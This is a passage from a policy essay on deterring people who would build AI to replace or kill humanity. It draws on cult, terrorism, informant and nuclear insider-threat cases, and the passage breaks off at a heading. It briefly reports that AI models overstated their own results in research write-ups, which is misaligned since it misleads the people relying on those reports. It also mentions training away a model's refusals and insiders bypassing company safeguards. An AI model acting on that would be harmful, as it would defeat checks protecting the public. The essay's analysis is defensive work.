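Some successionists say that intelligence or complexity is what matters, whoever or whatever has it. Critics reply that nothing has value unless it has value to someone. By one standard mathematical measure, the most complex universe possible would be random noise, with nobody there to enjoy it. A successionist can answer that a conscious machine would be someone too. The critics' argument is therefore much stronger against successionists who don't care whether the successor is conscious than against those who do.

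One critic compares successionists to a man who wants to replace a forest with plastic trees because they would be greener. A reader objected that a better forest is easy to imagine, with taller trees, more wildlife and no mosquitoes. The comparison fails to persuade successionists because they don't think humanity's replacements would be poor imitations.

The argument from consent is harder to rebut. Most people want their children to inherit the world, so anyone who wanted to replace humanity soon would have to force or trick them. Successionists sometimes answer that moral progress has often meant overruling people who wanted to exclude others, as when governments abolished slavery. But unlike abolition, which gave more people a share in the world, replacement would take that share from everyone who now has one. Successionists also answer that people might one day freely choose to raise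 artificial minds instead of children. Delegitimization aims only to make successionists give up the claim that they may impose a successor by force, and those who give this answer have already done so.

Critics also warn that the machine a developer builds may be worthless, even by the developer's own standards. Successionists reply that humanity may destroy itself anyway, and that a machine would then at least preserve intelligence. Suppose a surviving humanity and a good successor are equally valuable, and anything else is worth nothing. If humanity has a 30 per cent chance of destroying itself, replacing it makes sense only if the machine has a better than 70 per cent chance of being a good successor. For someone who values a good successor ten times as much as humanity, the threshold falls to 7 per cent.

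But even he has a reason to wait. Suppose a machine built now has a 20 per cent chance of turning out well, and humanity has a 30 per cent chance of destroying itself during a delay. By his own values, waiting is still better if the extra research would raise the machine's chance of turning out well above about 29 per cent, however highly he values a good successor.

This suggests asking successionists to leave the decision to later and wiser generations. Some opponents think this concedes too much, because a successionist can reply that he only ever meant that AI should take over eventually, and may then go on building a dangerous system today while defending a harmless claim about the distant future. Opponents should press him to say whether he supports a takeover now or only in the distant future. If he means only the distant future, he has no justification for haste or force. He may also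 be the best person to tell other successionists so, because, like the Libyan commanders, he could condemn the method without seeming to belong to the other side.

### When condemnation backfires

In December 1954 Charles Laughead had just lost his job for promoting Martin's prophecy, and newspapers were mocking him. Riecken, pretending to be a troubled believer, asked him what he really thought. Laughead said the press was crucifying him as others had crucified Jesus, in "the same pattern", and that he had given up too much to let himself doubt. The ridicule fitted the story he already believed, and losing his job had left him with less to go back to.

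Infiltrators can also strengthen a group's beliefs. One of the researchers' paid observers introduced herself by recounting a made-up dream about being rescued from a flood, and Martin took it as independent confirmation of her prophecy. An undercover officer in a group of extremists might strengthen the beliefs that his employers wanted to weaken.

Disapproval from fellow believers is harder to dismiss than disapproval from outsiders. Kelly reports that after the prophecy failed, a popular Detroit psychic kept one of the observers out of a séance because the observer was close to the Laugheads. The psychic also believed in messages from beyond, so the Laugheads could hardly blame the snub on closed-mindedness.

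Stigma can also leave a movement smaller but more hostile. After Reddit restricted a large forum for supporters of Donald Trump, many users moved to their own website. The new site attracted fewer newcomers, but its users' posts became more hostile. That result may be worthwhile if the aim is to stop a movement growing, but less so if the danger comes from a few committed people, who would now hear less from anyone who disagreed with them. Some opponents of successionism have discussed slogans that accuse its supporters of trying to murder children. Such a slogan might put off newcomers, but a researcher who had merely written an essay about machine successors would probably stop listening, and might find that only the extremists still wanted to talk to him.

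A lone omnicidal actor may not care what others think of him. He has no recruits to reassure, and if he hates humanity, its disgust may please him. Delegitimization might still influence him earlier, while he is undecided and reading other people's arguments. This is more likely if he sees himself as preventing suffering and a writer he admires rejects killing people as a way to do it. Delegitimization might also persuade a friend not to lend him money or computing power, but he won't need the friend's help if he already has both and AI agents do the work.

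## Leaving a committed movement

At a Wilson Center event, the psychologist John Horgan described disengagement as a change in behaviour, usually ceasing to take part in terrorism, and deradicalization as a change in belief. Either change can happen without the other. Someone who no longer believes that killing is justified may stay in his group because he could lose his home, his family and his freedom by leaving, while another member may quit for good and still believe everything the group taught him.

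Disengagement is often enough to protect the public. An engineer who leaves a dangerous AI project to work on weather forecasts no longer helps build it, even if he still thinks that machines should replace humans.

### Changing the offer

A member who has already broken the law may see giving in to a threat as worse than carrying on, so his decision depends heavily on what he is offered if he leaves.

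Suppose a member thinks he has a 30 per cent chance of conviction if he stays and keeps quiet, and a 90 per cent chance if he leaves and goes to the police. If the sentence is ten years, his expected time in prison is three years if he stays and nine if he leaves. Doubling the sentence raises these figures to six and eighteen, so the difference grows from six years to twelve. The heavier penalty might have discouraged him from joining, but now it gives him another reason to stay.

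If the government instead promised a three-year sentence to anyone who came forward, leaving would mean 2.7 years in prison on average, slightly less than staying. He could accept the offer without changing his mind about the cause. A job or a safe place to live could also make leaving the better choice for him.

An omnicidal leader probably has no other life that he wants to return to, but the people he depends on might.

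### Why people leave

*Why they leave* (Altier, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) examined 87 autobiographies by people who had been involved in terrorist groups. According to the Peace Science Digest's *Reasons for Leaving Terrorist Organizations*, the books appeared in English between 1912 and 2011, and their writers ranged from lookouts to bomb-makers. The writers described 185 periods of involvement and 170 departures. The researchers compared people who chose to leave with people who left involuntarily, for example through arrest.

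Those who chose to leave mostly blamed the group. They lost respect for its strategy, leaders or members, disliked their daily tasks, or burned out. Loss of faith in the ideology contributed to 29 per cent of decisions to leave. Outside attractions, such as a job, marriage or amnesty, mattered in some cases, but the researchers found no significant relationship between them and the decision to leave.

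Fear of becoming a victim of violence was among the reasons for leaving that people cited least in their memoirs. This counts against relying on threats, but memoirs are poor evidence about fear. Former members may prefer to write that their leader disgusted them rather than admit they were frightened, and most people who leave never write a book.

The more committed people were when they left, the less likely they were to mention outside attractions. Commitment may have made them harder to tempt, or the attractions may have already weakened the commitment of the less committed people. If the first explanation is right, job offers will mostly win over those who are less committed.

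A government can remove obstacles to leaving for people who are already fed up, but it can't easily cause the bullying by leaders or the tedious work that makes people fed up. *Contextualizing Disengagement* (Jensen, James and Yates, 2023) compared 25 American far-right extremists who had left with 25 who had not. It found that obstacles such as extremist relatives, poor job prospects and criminal convictions determined which influences could help someone leave. Fifty cases are too few to measure how much each obstacle matters, but unlike the memoirs, the study included people who had not left.

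### Kerry Noble's departure

Kerry Noble turned against the violence of the Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord in 1984, the year before he negotiated with the FBI during the siege of the group. He had moved to its commune with his wife in 1977 as a young preacher, when it was a rural Christian community waiting for hard times. Over the next few years its members adopted a racist theology and stockpiled weapons, and Noble became an elder and wrote much of the group's literature. Many families left after its leader, James Ellison, took a second wife, but Noble stayed.

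In 1984 he carried a briefcase containing a bomb into a church in Kansas City with a mainly gay congregation, planning to leave it there. By his own account, he sat through part of the service, watched people greet one another and worship much as his own congregation did, and pictured what the bomb would do to them. He then left and took the bomb with him.

After abandoning the attack, he went back to the compound and stayed in the movement. His wife, children and most of his friends lived there, and he had helped to run an organisation that was committing serious crimes. The siege finally gave him a way to leave without deserting anyone, because the whole group could surrender together. He went to prison for about two years for a weapons conspiracy. He later wrote a memoir, *Tabernacle of Hate*, and spent years giving talks about how he had been drawn in.

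Noble's story fits the pattern Altier and colleagues found, since he recoiled from what the group wanted him to do before he had given up its ideas. But the story comes from his memoir, and nobody can check what he was thinking in the church. We also cannot tell whether he would have left if the siege had not broken up the group. If he had known of someone he could safely call in 1984, the authorities might have learned about the bomb months before they surrounded the compound.

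### What held Aum's members

From 1986, Aum Shinrikyo required its full-time followers to give up all their possessions and their secular lives, according to *Reactions to the Aum Affair* (Watanabe, 1997). A follower who began to doubt Asahara some years later had no savings, a gap in his employment record and perhaps parents he had refused to see. To admit that Asahara was a fraud, the follower also had to admit that he had made these sacrifices for nothing. He might also fear execution or retaliation by Aum.

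Many members also didn't want to lose the sense of purpose they had found in Aum. The novelist Haruki Murakami interviewed eight current and former members after the subway attack, and most told him they did not regret joining. They had not found that purpose in ordinary life, and an office job would have given them an income without replacing it.

The arrests of 1995 made it safer to leave, but the public was now terrified of anyone connected with Aum. Watanabe reports that television stations showed 40 to 50 hours of Aum coverage a week. Some of Aum's oldest opponents asked for restraint. The lawyer Taro Takimoto, whom Aum had tried to kill, and the journalist Shoko Egawa argued that most ordinary members were sincere and innocent, and that cornering them would make it harder to return to society. Takimoto also helped former members set up a support group, the Canary Association.

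From 1990, villages refused to register Aum's followers as residents, which shut them out of public services, including schools for their children. The village of Namino eventually paid Aum 920 million yen to leave, and the followers there moved to Kamikuishiki.

In the late 1990s, similar campaigns began in towns across several prefectures. When newspapers named a shop that Aum owned, the members who worked there lost their jobs. In Ryugasaki, 12,570 people signed a petition to keep Asahara's children out of school, and the city relented only after a lawsuit. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that towns could not refuse to register Aum's followers.

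The residents had reasons to be afraid, because Aum's leadership did not officially admit its crimes until 1999 and members were looking for houses where they could live together. When human rights campaigners visited one group of protesters, a resident challenged them to take some Aum members home, and the campaigners took two.

These campaigns mostly targeted people who were still in Aum, but neighbours and employers can't easily tell former members from current ones. A doubting follower who watched the news would have had little reason to expect a welcome outside. *Combating the Terrorist Stigma* suggests that officials can help a little. Telling people that an offender had completed a rehabilitation programme reduced one measure of stigmatising behaviour and increased one measure of support, even among people who usually opposed reintegration.

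### Do exit programmes work?

Exit programmes offer counselling, training, mentors or practical help with leaving, and sometimes religious or political debate. These programmes look successful because few people convicted of terrorism commit it again. *Recidivism After Terrorism Convictions in Belgium* (Vande Velde and Mine, 2026) followed 407 people, of whom ten (2.5 per cent) were convicted of another terrorist offence and 18.7 per cent of any new offence, most often a traffic violation. In the United States, *The Terrorism Recidivism Study (TRS)* found that 11 of 354 released offenders (about 3.1 per cent) had reoffended.

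But neither study tested a programme. Long sentences and close surveillance might explain the low rates, and some offences go undetected. The Belgian records do not show who was still in prison, and Vande Velde and Mine left out 208 people convicted in their absence because nobody could reliably track them. HSToday contrasts an American terrorism rate of 1.6 per cent with the 44 per cent of a sample of state prisoners rearrested within a year. That comparison is weak evidence about rehabilitation because the two groups differ in many ways besides whether anyone tried to help them.

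Low reoffending rates also make programmes hard to test. Suppose 3 per cent of offenders would return to terrorism without help, and a programme halved that figure. Researchers would need about 1,500 people in the programme and 1,500 outside it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Belgium convicted only 657 people of terrorism between 2006 and 2024. Britain's programme worked with 199 people in 2025/26, according to the Home Office's *Fact sheet desistance and disengagement programme* (2019, since updated).

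Reviewers have found very little good evidence. Lewis, Marsden and colleagues (2024), in *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence*, searched for studies that compared people who received tailored support with similar people who did not, and found none that met their standards. *Non‐Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2025) reviewed work with young people outside the justice system and found one such study. In an East African city, at-risk young people who received support at home as well as group sessions were less likely to join a violent group than those who attended only the sessions, but the reviewers judged the study to be at serious risk of bias.

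Reviews with looser standards include more studies, but their results are still inconclusive. *Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Tertiary Prevention Programs* covered 17 evaluations and found that education, job training and help with social life seemed to work better than attempts to change beliefs, but it also found serious weaknesses in the studies. *Evaluations of countering violent extremism programs* covered 74 evaluations, some of them of programmes for people who had never joined a group. Of the 74, 32 per cent found success, 55 per cent limited success and 8 per cent failure.

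Maiberg (2026), in *Why do we not have successful deradicalisation programmes?*, reports that only about half of providers assess participants' progress with standard tools or set criteria. One scholar told her that people who call their approach a success "either lie or simply do not know what they are talking about".

A participant may also pretend to change. People on probation in Britain can go back to prison if they refuse to engage with the programme, so attendance is weak evidence that they have changed. Usman Khan was taking part in it and wearing a GPS tag when he killed two people near London Bridge in November 2019. Some had considered him a "poster boy" for rehabilitation, according to Almendron's *The London Bridge knife attacker was a bad risk for release*. His case is a good reason to keep watching people who appear to have changed, though one case can't show that the programme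 fails in general.

The evidence therefore supports making it easier to leave, but not trusting a programme to make a dangerous person safe.

### A way out of an extreme AI project

An engineer who wanted to leave an extreme AI project would need to know what would happen to him if he talked. Two members of Aum who confessed received very different sentences. Kazuaki Okazaki, one of the Sakamoto family's killers, left Aum in 1990 and anonymously sent the police a map showing where the child was buried, but he also used his knowledge to get money from Asahara. He confessed in 1995. The court accepted that he had come forward voluntarily but sentenced him to death, and Japan hanged him in 2018. Ikuo Hayashi, a doctor who released sarin on the subway, confessed while in custody on another charge. Prosecutors asked for life imprisonment instead of death, and the court agreed. A member thinking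 of confessing could not have predicted which sentence he would get.

A government could publish in advance the terms it offers anyone who reports a project before it has hurt anybody. For example, it could promise immunity for renting computing power under a false name and a much shorter sentence for stealing model weights. An engineer should be able to ask a lawyer how the terms apply to him without giving his name. If he has broken no law, he may need only a phone number to call.

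He might also need protection, and an offer that doesn't cover his family may not be enough to persuade him to talk. In 1980 Patrizio Peci, a commander in Italy's Red Brigades, began telling the police what he knew, which led to dozens of arrests. The following year the Red Brigades kidnapped and murdered his brother.

An AI engineer should find paid work more easily than a preacher from an Arkansas commune did. But his new employer should not immediately give him access to dangerous systems, since the movement may have sent him or he may change his mind about leaving. If his visa depends on his old employer, he will also need permission to stay in the country.

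Former members could tell a developer what leaving is like and help him find a new purpose. Four of the twelve exit workers Maiberg interviewed had once been extremists themselves, though nobody has shown that former extremists do the job better than others. An exit programme should not require the developer to renounce his belief in machine successors, because that would put off people who are willing to stop but not to recant, and would teach the rest to lie about their beliefs.

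### Does leniency weaken deterrence?

If people know they can escape punishment by confessing, they may be more willing to join. In the earlier example, a recruit who stayed silent had an expected punishment of three years in prison. Knowing he could get the shorter sentence by coming forward would reduce that to 2.7 years, so the offer would hardly weaken the original threat. But if the police already had enough evidence that he had a 90 per cent chance of conviction whether or not he came forward, the offer would cut his expected punishment from 9 years to 2.7. Leniency should therefore shrink as the police gather evidence, and go mainly to the first person who comes forward.

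Under American antitrust policy since 1993, the first company to report a price-fixing cartel before an investigation begins automatically escapes criminal charges. Applications for this leniency rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The economist Nathan Miller found that the government discovered more cartels at first and then fewer than before the policy, which suggests that companies had become warier of forming them. Fanatics may not care about money as companies do, but some of the people they hire will.

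Leniency can still be hard to accept. Marco Barbone, who killed the Italian journalist Walter Tobagi in 1980, informed on other militants and was free about three years later, which outraged many Italians. Such a deal is easier to defend when it prevents further deaths than when it only helps to solve old crimes, and that is another reason to reserve the best terms for early disclosure.

Offering rewards for testimony also encourages lies. In 1985 an Italian court convicted the television presenter Enzo Tortora of drug trafficking on the word of informers from the Camorra, the Naples crime organisation. An appeal court cleared him a year later. Prosecutors should therefore have other evidence before charging anyone an informer names. Someone leaving an AI project may be able to supply code, messages and rental records, which are easier to check than his memory of a conversation.

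## Technical specialists the project would need

A project leader who wants everyone dead may not care what a court does to him. But if he can't build the AI system himself, he needs engineers who can, and most of them want to go on living. A government that can't deter the leader may still be able to deter them, and he may struggle to replace the skills of any who leave.

### Reaching a leader through his helpers

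Davis and Jenkins think it is a mistake to ask whether al-Qaida can be deterred without specifying which members, from doing what, and in what circumstances, because the answer to the general question will seem to be no. They divide a terrorist organisation into roles, from leaders to outside suppliers. They also trace how a recruit moves from disaffection through indoctrination and training to a big mission, and they see chances to intervene along the way.

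Trager and Zagorcheva add that deterring individuals slows a group down only if it has trouble replacing them, and they think modern terrorist networks often replace people easily. But a good AI researcher is much harder to replace than a driver, and finding another may take a group years.

Suppose a leader approaches specialists one at a time. Each has a 10 per cent chance of accepting and a 5 per cent chance of reporting him, and otherwise says no and keeps quiet. An acceptance is twice as likely as a report to come first, so he has about a 67 per cent chance of filling the post before anyone reports him. If he needs three different specialists, the chance of filling all three posts falls to about 30 per cent.

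Now suppose that threats and a good reporting system cut the chance of acceptance to 5 per cent and raise the chance of a report to 10 per cent. His chance of filling one post falls to 33 per cent, and of filling all three to about 4 per cent. In the earlier model of his decision, he went ahead only if he thought his chance of success was above about 4.8 per cent, so he would now do better not to start, even if a full team were certain to succeed. This deterrence by denial works even though he is as fanatical as before.

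Refusals achieve much less if nobody reports the developer. If he had plenty of specialists to ask, halving the chance that each one accepts would only make him ask twice as many.

Trager and Zagorcheva recommend early threats partly because people hesitate to begin something that will probably fail. That reason applies to helpers who want the attack to succeed, but a salaried engineer earns the same whether or not the project works, so its poor prospects won't deter him. An early threat may still deter him because he has done nothing illegal yet and can take another job.

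They also suggest that investigators can trace an attack's financiers afterwards, and that a record of punishing them will deter others. An attack that killed everyone would leave no one to investigate it, so this deterrent would work only if donors and engineers feared punishment for helping with a project that was unfinished or had failed.

### How Aum found its scientists

Aum Shinrikyo mostly relied on specialists who already believed in its leader. Danzig and colleagues profile six men who led its scientific work, including a physicist from a steel company, an engineer who had left Japan's space agency after a month, and a graduate student who had worked on viruses. All six first came to Aum between 1986 and 1989, before it began making weapons in 1990. They came because they were interested in yoga or supernatural powers, or hoped to explain strange experiences.

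Masami Tsuchiya, Aum's best chemist, probably joined for religious reasons. Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed him, report that he felt he had left his body during his first session at Aum in 1989. He stopped attending university the next year. In 1991 his parents shut him in at home, but he escaped, took vows and spent his first year on religious training. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) repeats a report that he joined because Aum had better research facilities than his university, in which case a better job might have kept him away. But a chemist who had come for the laboratories would probably have wanted to use them sooner.

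No threat could have stopped these men when they joined, because they were joining a yoga and meditation group. Some then had very little time to change their minds. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a newly qualified doctor, became a full-time member on 31 August 1989. Nine weeks later he helped kill the Sakamoto family. Danzig and colleagues think the leaders chose him for the killing because of his medical training.

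The murders left Nakagawa nervous and depressed. Asahara shut him for a month in a cell barely big enough to lie down in, where videos of Asahara's sermons played day and night. Nakagawa told the researchers that this built his trust in Asahara. He later helped make chemical weapons. A warning about what Aum was becoming might have reached him during those nine weeks, but hardly anyone outside the group knew enough to give one.

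Asahara also made it harder for doubters to speak up. One of his followers testified that Asahara always used several people for a crime, and that each expected someone else to object if it was wrong.

Relying on believers kept Aum's secrets but left it short of skills. Instead of advertising for a bacteriologist, as a company would, Aum gave the work to its virus researcher, Seiichi Endo, who ranked high more because of his religious standing and fundraising than his biology. Tsuchiya was skilled but ranked low, and his superiors scolded him when he protested that they had chosen the wrong method. Outsiders could not give a second opinion. A senior member tried and failed to recruit a Russian engineer with relevant experience.

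Aum sought out some people for their skills or positions. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that Aum recruited soldiers, police officers and employees of technology companies, some of whom helped it steal documents. About a hundred members helped build and run its chemical weapons factory. Bleek thinks ordinary members often didn't know what they were working on, while about a dozen insiders carried out the crimes.

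A leader has to choose between believers, who are hard to deter but may lack the right skills, and outside experts, who have the skills but may refuse to help or may reveal the project. Aum was so dangerous because Tsuchiya, unusually, was both a believer and a very good chemist.

### Paying experts to stay away

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, governments worried about its weapons experts. Between 30,000 and 75,000 senior scientists had worked on its missiles and its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and many lost much of their pay. The United States and its partners set up science centres in Moscow and Kyiv to pay them for peaceful research, such as work on cancer drugs and reactor safety. The first projects began in 1994.

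GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), an audit for the US Congress, found that the United States had funded work for about 9,700 senior scientists by the end of 2000. That was 12 to 32 per cent of the total, depending on the estimate used. They earned $20 to $22 a day, when the average daily wage was about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. Congress had provided $227 million. The auditors examined 35 projects and found that the centres were following their monitoring procedures.

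In 2000, three-quarters of the scientists worked 100 days or fewer on American-funded projects. The centres could not check what the scientists did on other days, and the agreements didn't forbid them from continuing weapons research for their own institutes. Four biological institutes under the Russian defence ministry had never applied for a project, so the programme could not reach some of the people who worried American officials most. GAO also found that the State Department relied on the scientists' own governments to confirm that they had worked on weapons.

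Later evidence is mixed. In 2005 Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber published a survey of 602 Russian scientists. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and those who had received Western grants were less willing. But the grants may have gone to people who were already less willing, and scientists who would consider such a job might not take it. In 2007 American auditors examined a similar programme run by the Department of Energy. More than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists in the projects they checked had not claimed any weapons experience, and some institutes were using the money to attract younger scientists. Russia withdrew from the Moscow centre in 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

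The grants probably did some good, since a scientist who can feed his family has less reason to sell what he knows. But good AI researchers already earn high salaries, so a similar scheme would make more sense if AI companies automated their research and laid off many of these researchers. Even then, the scheme would do little to deter someone like Tsuchiya, who gave up his career for his beliefs.

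### What might stop an AI specialist

A leader who hires ordinary engineers has a strong reason to lie to them about the project, because learning that he meant to kill everyone, including them, would be enough to deter most of them. Such lies limit any measure that works only on people who know the project's purpose.

| Lever | Must the specialist know the purpose? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
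| Prosecution for helping with a planned attack | Yes | The leader can keep him ignorant |
| Prosecution for an earlier crime, such as stealing model weights | No | Some projects need no such crime |
| Loss of his career | No, if employers distrust anyone who has worked on a secret project | It means little to someone who expects the world to end |
| A professional rule against helping to kill people | Yes | A believer may think the killing is justified |
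| A professional rule against working for undisclosed owners | No | Nobody can bar him from the profession |
| Protected reporting | No, but he must suspect something | He may not trust the protection |
| Better work elsewhere | No | It rarely attracts believers |

Whether a helper is guilty of a crime usually depends on what they knew. For example, one American statute makes it a crime to give expert help while knowing or intending that it will be used for terrorism. Prosecutors could charge more people if they didn't have to prove this, but those people would include engineers whom the leader had deceived. Fisher warns that deterring each part of a terrorist organisation would push the United States into policies that conflict with its values. Punishing people who helped innocently would be one such policy. It would also discourage these people from reporting the project once they understood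 its purpose.

Even specialists who know the project's purpose may stay. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project to counter Germany's attempt to build a bomb, and he left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, although many had joined for the same reason. By then they had spent years on a fascinating problem with people they admired. The work and colleagues on an AI project could hold the same attraction for an engineer.

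A professional rule is more useful if people can follow it before they suspect anything. For example, an association of AI engineers could advise its members not to work on a powerful model unless they know who owns it, who pays for it and who outside the project checks its safety. A hostile project leader could lie about these things, but engineers could check some of what the leader says.

An engineer who became suspicious of the project would need someone to report it to. A California law in force since January 2026 protects certain employees of frontier AI developers who report catastrophic risks. It might not cover someone in a small group working on a copied model, the kind of person a government would most want to hear from. Extending the protection to anyone who reports a dangerous AI project in good faith would have few drawbacks.

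### When AI does the specialists' work

With AI agents, a leader could avoid having to choose between believers and experts. If he runs an open-weight model on his own machines, nobody else sees his requests, and he may be able to train away its refusals. How much the agents help him depends on which parts of a specialist's job they can do.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how efficiently AI chooses experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. Jaffe and Sherburn found that AI's efficiency at this work had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Opus 5.5 is a closed model, so a group that relied on open-weight models would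 have to wait for them to catch up.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) found AI models much weaker at inventing something new. Two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

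An AI model can be good at choosing experiments but poor at inventing methods. A group trying to outdo the leading AI companies would need new methods, so it would probably still need several excellent researchers and a great deal of computing power. Adapting a published model mostly requires known methods, and AI can already do much of that work.

According to Epoch AI, write-ups by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 also overstated their results. A leader without technical training might believe such a write-up and spend a year on a system that didn't work, much as Aum's leaders kept producing biological weapons that harmed nobody. A hostile group that adapts an existing model therefore probably still needs one or two people who can tell a real result from a false one. That may not be true for long, since models are improving quickly and a group can learn from its failures.

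Replacing even some of the specialists with AI agents would weaken deterrence considerably. In the earlier example, threats and reporting cut the leader's chance of filling three posts to about 4 per cent, too low for him to start. If AI agents filled two of the posts, he would need only one human specialist. His chance of finding one would be 33 per cent, and the same threats would no longer deter him.

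The remaining specialist, who judges whether the system works, would be harder to deceive than the others because he has to know what it is supposed to do. He is therefore more likely to discover the leader's purpose and be horrified by it. But a leader who can judge the results himself doesn't have to tell anyone what the system is for.

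## Insiders with access to dangerous systems

The leader of a secret project has to find skilled people, computers and a model, but an engineer at a leading AI company already has all of these at work. Customer checks and misuse filters are meant to stop outsiders, and building security admits him as an employee. He also learns which alarms his colleagues ignore. In the earlier model of the developer's decision, his job raises p, his chance of success, and lowers K, the cost of trying, because the company pays him while he prepares.

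Bunn and Sagan (2014) report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Bunn once visited a Russian institute that kept weapons-grade material behind two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian. Staff switched off the more sensitive American detector on Thursdays because a neighbouring building gave off so much radiation that day. Everyone who worked there knew when the detector would be off, which an outsider could have exploited only by luck.

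### Believers, thieves, spies and whistleblowers

What might deter an insider depends on his motive. Thieves usually want money and the freedom to spend it. Leonid Smirnov, a trusted employee at a Russian nuclear plant, stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. A spy usually wants to keep his job so he can keep passing secrets. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow inside the FBI, searched its database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. The US Justice Department listed his belief that he could get away with spying among his reasons for starting, so a greater risk of discovery might have stopped him.

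Some insiders use their access to serve a cause. In 1982 Rodney Wilkinson, working with the African National Congress, set off explosives on a reactor at South Africa's Koeberg nuclear plant, which had not yet begun operating. Such an insider may need access only once, so the threat of dismissal does little to deter him. At an AI company, an insider with a cause might publish a model's weights because he thought the model deserved to be free, or disable a safeguard because he wanted a catastrophe.

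A whistleblower discloses information to warn a regulator or the public about a danger. He may copy files in secret, as a thief or spy would, so a security team can't always tell his intent from the act. But a company that treats whistleblowers as traitors will frighten off the people most likely to report a dangerous colleague.

### How the nuclear programme works

A personnel reliability program continuously checks people who have access to dangerous materials or systems and removes their access when concerns arise. The US military has run one for nuclear weapons since the early 1960s. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual amended in 2022, sets out the procedure.

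Commanders must first keep the number of posts with access to a minimum. A post is "critical" if it involves both access and technical knowledge, such as missile crew member, and "controlled" if it involves access alone, such as crane operator. Cooks and clerks who have no access are outside the programme.

Before a candidate takes one of these posts, a certifying official reviews their background investigation and personnel file, and medical staff review their health records. The official then interviews the candidate in person. The candidate must also take drug tests and show that they are likely to be good at the work.

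The checks continue for as long as he holds the post. The official must observe him often and can see his medical, police and credit records. Investigators repeat the background check every five years. He must report anything that might make him or his colleagues unreliable.

If a problem comes up, the official can suspend him from nuclear duties for three months and extend the suspension to a year. Someone going through a painful divorce might step aside for a few weeks and then return. If the official decides he no longer meets the standard, he loses his certification. He receives the reasons in writing, and a second official reviews the decision.

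The two-person rule adds a safeguard that doesn't depend on judging anyone's character. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two people present must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The manual also forbids pairing two people whose background investigations are both unfinished.

Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, published figures for every year from 1975 to 1990, including these:

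| Year | People in the programme | People removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1981 | 109,025 | 5,235 | 4.8% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1987 | 94,321 | 2,524 | 2.7% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Drug abuse accounted for 30 per cent of removals over the whole period and alcohol for 11 per cent. Others lost their certification for negligence, a court martial or a poor attitude. Abrams thinks the share fell mainly because the military introduced drug testing and a "zero tolerance" policy in 1981. The programme found many people who were unreliable in ordinary ways, but we can't tell from these figures whether it would have caught a sober, diligent officer who wanted to start a war.

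Colleagues often did not report warning signs. According to a senior Pentagon official cited in GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), supervisors rarely learned of a problem from colleagues' reports. In January 1990 Shyam Drizpaul, a certified technician on a nuclear missile submarine, shot dead two crewmates and a shop assistant before killing himself. His colleagues had known that he drank heavily, carried an unauthorised handgun and said he had no problem with killing. A year earlier, a certified Marine who had talked about suicide shot himself on guard duty. His colleagues had thought he was joking.

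### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, sent the letters and acted alone. He killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

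Investigators traced the spores to a flask that Ivins had created and maintained. They ruled out the other people who had access to it and found it suspicious that he had worked unusual hours in the laboratory just before each mailing.

But the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), which the FBI had requested, found that the genetic link was weaker than the Justice Department had stated. The spores were consistent with the flask, but some of the mutations they shared could have arisen independently, and the investigators had not explored this rigorously. The review concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. It took no position on Ivins's guilt because it had not examined the other evidence.

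A court later allowed a panel made up mostly of psychiatrists to study Ivins's medical records. CBS News' *Panel* reports that the panel found he had a long psychiatric history when the laboratory hired him in 1980, and that he would have lost his security clearance if officials had known. He left this history off his annual medical forms. But he had given investigators a psychiatrist's name and signed waivers for his records, and they never interviewed her or read the records. Colleagues saw him deteriorate in his last months at work, and once saw him with a black eye from a drunken fall, but they didn't report it.

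These criticisms of the screening would hold even if Ivins were innocent, because investigators who missed his history could have missed someone else's. But the criticisms don't mean that a psychiatric history identifies a poisoner. The panel did not use a "bioterrorist profile", and none of its members thought one existed, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012).

A test of ideology probably would not have caught Ivins either. Bunn and Sagan accept that he probably sent the letters, but think he mainly wanted to revive interest in the threat of anthrax and may not have meant to kill anyone.

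The investigators had earlier suspected Steven Hatfill, who used to work at the same laboratory. He had had access to the same strain of anthrax and had taken an antibiotic used against it, though an infection explained the prescriptions. They eventually cleared him because he had never had access to the rooms where the flask was kept. By then he had spent years under public suspicion, and the government paid about $5.8 million to settle his lawsuit. Limits on access therefore also protect innocent employees, because investigators can rule out people who could not have reached the material.

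### Why people ignore warnings

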